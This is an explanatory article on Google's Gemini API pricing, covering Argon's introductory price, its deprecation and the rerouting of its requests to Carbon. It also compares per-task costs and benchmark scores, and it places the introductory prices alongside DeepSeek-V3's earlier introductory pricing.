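Neon used about 15% more output tokens per task than Carbon, so it cost less only because its tokens were cheaper. During the introductory period, Carbon would have cost $3.88 a task, half its price since 1 December, which would have made Neon about two-thirds more expensive. Since 1 December, Carbon has been about 20% more expensive than Neon.

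On the firm's separate index for coding agents, Neon scored 59 and cost $6.86 a task. Claude Opus 5.5 and Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 both scored 58, at $12.61 and $15.47.

These figures come from different tests than Argon's $3.98 per task at the standard price. Artificial Analysis gave Argon its score of 53 on version 4.3.2 of the index, whereas Carbon's first score, 59, came from version 5.0, which Franzen described as updated and harder. The average cost per task depends on the tasks, so the October and November costs can't show how much cheaper Argon is.

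The scores aren't directly comparable either. GPT-6 Astra scored 57 on version 5.0, four points higher than on the old version, while Argon's 53 is from the old version. Adding four points to Argon's score wouldn't give its score on version 5.0, because the change may differ between models.

Carbon and Argon have identical token prices, so Carbon can cost more for the same task only if it uses more tokens or saves less through caching. Google warns that Carbon can use more reasoning tokens on complex work. Carbon therefore probably costs more per task than Argon, but the size of the difference is unknown.

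### Where developers can still buy Argon

In its 1 December release notes, Google also announced that it had deprecated Argon. The model still works, but on 15 December it will disappear from the menu in AI Studio, and requests for it on the Gemini API will go to Carbon and be billed at Carbon's rates.

By then, Argon will have been on general sale on the Gemini API for 63 days, 49 of them at the launch price of $2 and $10, which was in practice its normal price. The "standard" price of $4 and $20 will have applied to Argon for only two weeks and is mostly the price of its successor.

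Google Cloud has a different schedule. In early December, its migration guide still listed Argon as generally available and named it as one of three models that Gemini 3.1 Pro users could move to. The guide also gives a retirement date of 13 October 2027 "or later". This date is almost certainly Argon's, because it is exactly a year after the model's release, and the date for Gemini 3.8 Flash is also a year after that model came out.

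Some models may get less than a full year, though. The same guide appears to give 28 January 2027 as the retirement date for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash, about six months after their release.

| Where | Argon's status on 6 December 2026 | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | Replaced by Neon on 18 November | – |
| Antigravity | Unclear | Unclear |
| Gemini API and AI Studio | On sale but deprecated | Requests go to Carbon from 15 December |
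| Google Cloud | Generally available | Retirement probably no earlier than 13 October 2027 |

Two months is a short time to offer a flagship model, but Google has withdrawn other finished models almost as quickly. Gemini 3.7 Flash was available on the same API for eight weeks. Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash, a video model, became generally available on 27 August, and Google scheduled its requests to go to a successor from 3 December.

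Google's assurances can also be short-lived. On 18 September, Google wrote that its Gemini 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and would stay on the API "until further notice". It deprecated two of them, 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash, 45 days later.

### What changes when requests go to Carbon

A program that calls Argon will keep working after 15 December, because Carbon accepts the same kind of requests and has the same rate limits, but the bill may rise. If Carbon used 30,000 output tokens for the law firm's request instead of 20,000, the cost would go from 49.6 cents to 69.6 cents.

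The answers may also take longer. At Carbon's 57 tokens a second, 20,000 tokens take almost six minutes, compared with just over three at the 105 tokens a second that ModelIndex measured for Argon in October. The comparison is rough because different firms measured the two speeds, but a program that times out after five minutes could start to fail.

Google advises developers to check three settings before the switch: the thinking level, the maximum number of output tokens and how long their software waits for a reply. An output limit that suited Argon might cut Carbon off before it finishes reasoning. For faster responses and fewer tokens per turn, Google points developers to Neon instead.

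None of those settings addresses the difference in hallucination rates. A firm that approved Argon after testing it on its contracts hasn't tested Carbon, and its software will give no obvious sign that the model has changed. The firm needs to repeat its tests on Carbon before 15 December or move to Google Cloud, where it can probably keep Argon.

### What introductory prices do to buyers

A temporary price is riskiest for a business that bases its own prices on it. Suppose the law firm's software supplier charges its customers 50 cents for each contract comparison. In November, each comparison cost the supplier 24.8 cents on Argon, leaving a margin of 25.2 cents. Argon's price has since doubled, which cuts the margin by 98%, to 0.4 cents.

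The supplier could save 12.4 cents per comparison by moving to Neon, but switching also costs money. Google Cloud recommends that customers repeat their tests of the software, answer quality and performance under heavy use. If that takes an engineer 40 hours at $100 an hour, the supplier has to sell about 32,000 comparisons to recover the $4,000. A large supplier would do that quickly, but a small one might never sell that many and would have to accept the higher price or charge its customers more.

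Introductory prices also distort comparisons between models. Tests and reviews published at launch use the introductory price, and people keep citing them after that price ends. Argon, for example, cost less per task than GPT-6 Astra only while its introductory price lasted.

#### The Flash models

Google's Flash models show that a fixed token price doesn't guarantee a fixed cost. Gemini 3.7 Flash's introductory price was due to last until 31 December, but almost three months before then, Google began sending requests for the older model to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

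The token prices were the same, $0.75 for input and $3.75 for output, so Google kept its promise in a literal sense. But 3.8 Flash cost about 40% more per task, according to Shao. On 1 January 2027, the token prices will double to $1.50 and $7.50. If the 40% increase applied to a customer's work, a job that cost $100 in August would cost $280 in January with the same code.

Former users of Gemini 2.5 Pro have even less time to benefit from the introductory price. Google began sending their requests to 3.8 Flash on 1 December, 31 days before the price doubles.

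From January, 3.8 Flash will also no longer be the cheap option. It will cost as much as the newer Hydrogen for fresh input and output, and twice as much for cached input. Anyone who chose 3.8 Flash for its price may want to compare the two before the end of the month.

#### DeepSeek's offer

Google didn't invent this practice. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, launched its V3 model in December 2024 with an introductory price that expired on 8 February 2025:

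| Dollars per million tokens | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, introductory price | $0.14 | $0.014 | $0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3, from 8 February 2025 | $0.27 | $0.07 | $1.10 |

DeepSeek's increase was harder to budget for than Google's because its three rates rose by different amounts. The price of fresh input almost doubled, the price of output almost quadrupled, and the price of cached input rose to five times what it had been. A bill with the law firm's mix of tokens would have risen to about three and a half times its earlier amount, while a buyer who looked only at the fresh input price would have expected it to double.

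#### The case for introductory prices

The offers do help buyers, because token use is hard to predict and a buyer learns far more from running a new model on real work for a few weeks than from reading a price list. At the launch price, Argon's customers could do this for half of what it would cost now.

Buyers with a one-time job can keep the whole saving. A firm that used Argon in November to summarize 20 years of contracts paid half price and has no further bills for it. If the job had needed 500 million fresh input tokens and 50 million output tokens, it would have cost $1,500 instead of $3,000.

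Google also published the later price and its starting date when it released Argon, so buyers could budget for $4 and $20 from the first day. That is much fairer than an unannounced increase. Competition can also soften the increase. Neon was already on sale when Argon's price doubled, and a customer who switched paid only 50% more than in November, provided that Neon used the same number of tokens.

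A low price brings in customers who might otherwise stay with a rival, and Google particularly needed them after its summer delays. Cutting the price of a new flagship is an odd choice for a company short of computing capacity. The cut and its timing suggest, but do not prove, that Google cared more about winning developers back than about earning as much as possible from each chip.

Argon's offer was good for people who were testing the model or had a single large job, but risky for anyone building a lasting product. The published price increase was the smaller risk because they could plan for it, but they had only two weeks' notice that requests for Argon would go to a different model.
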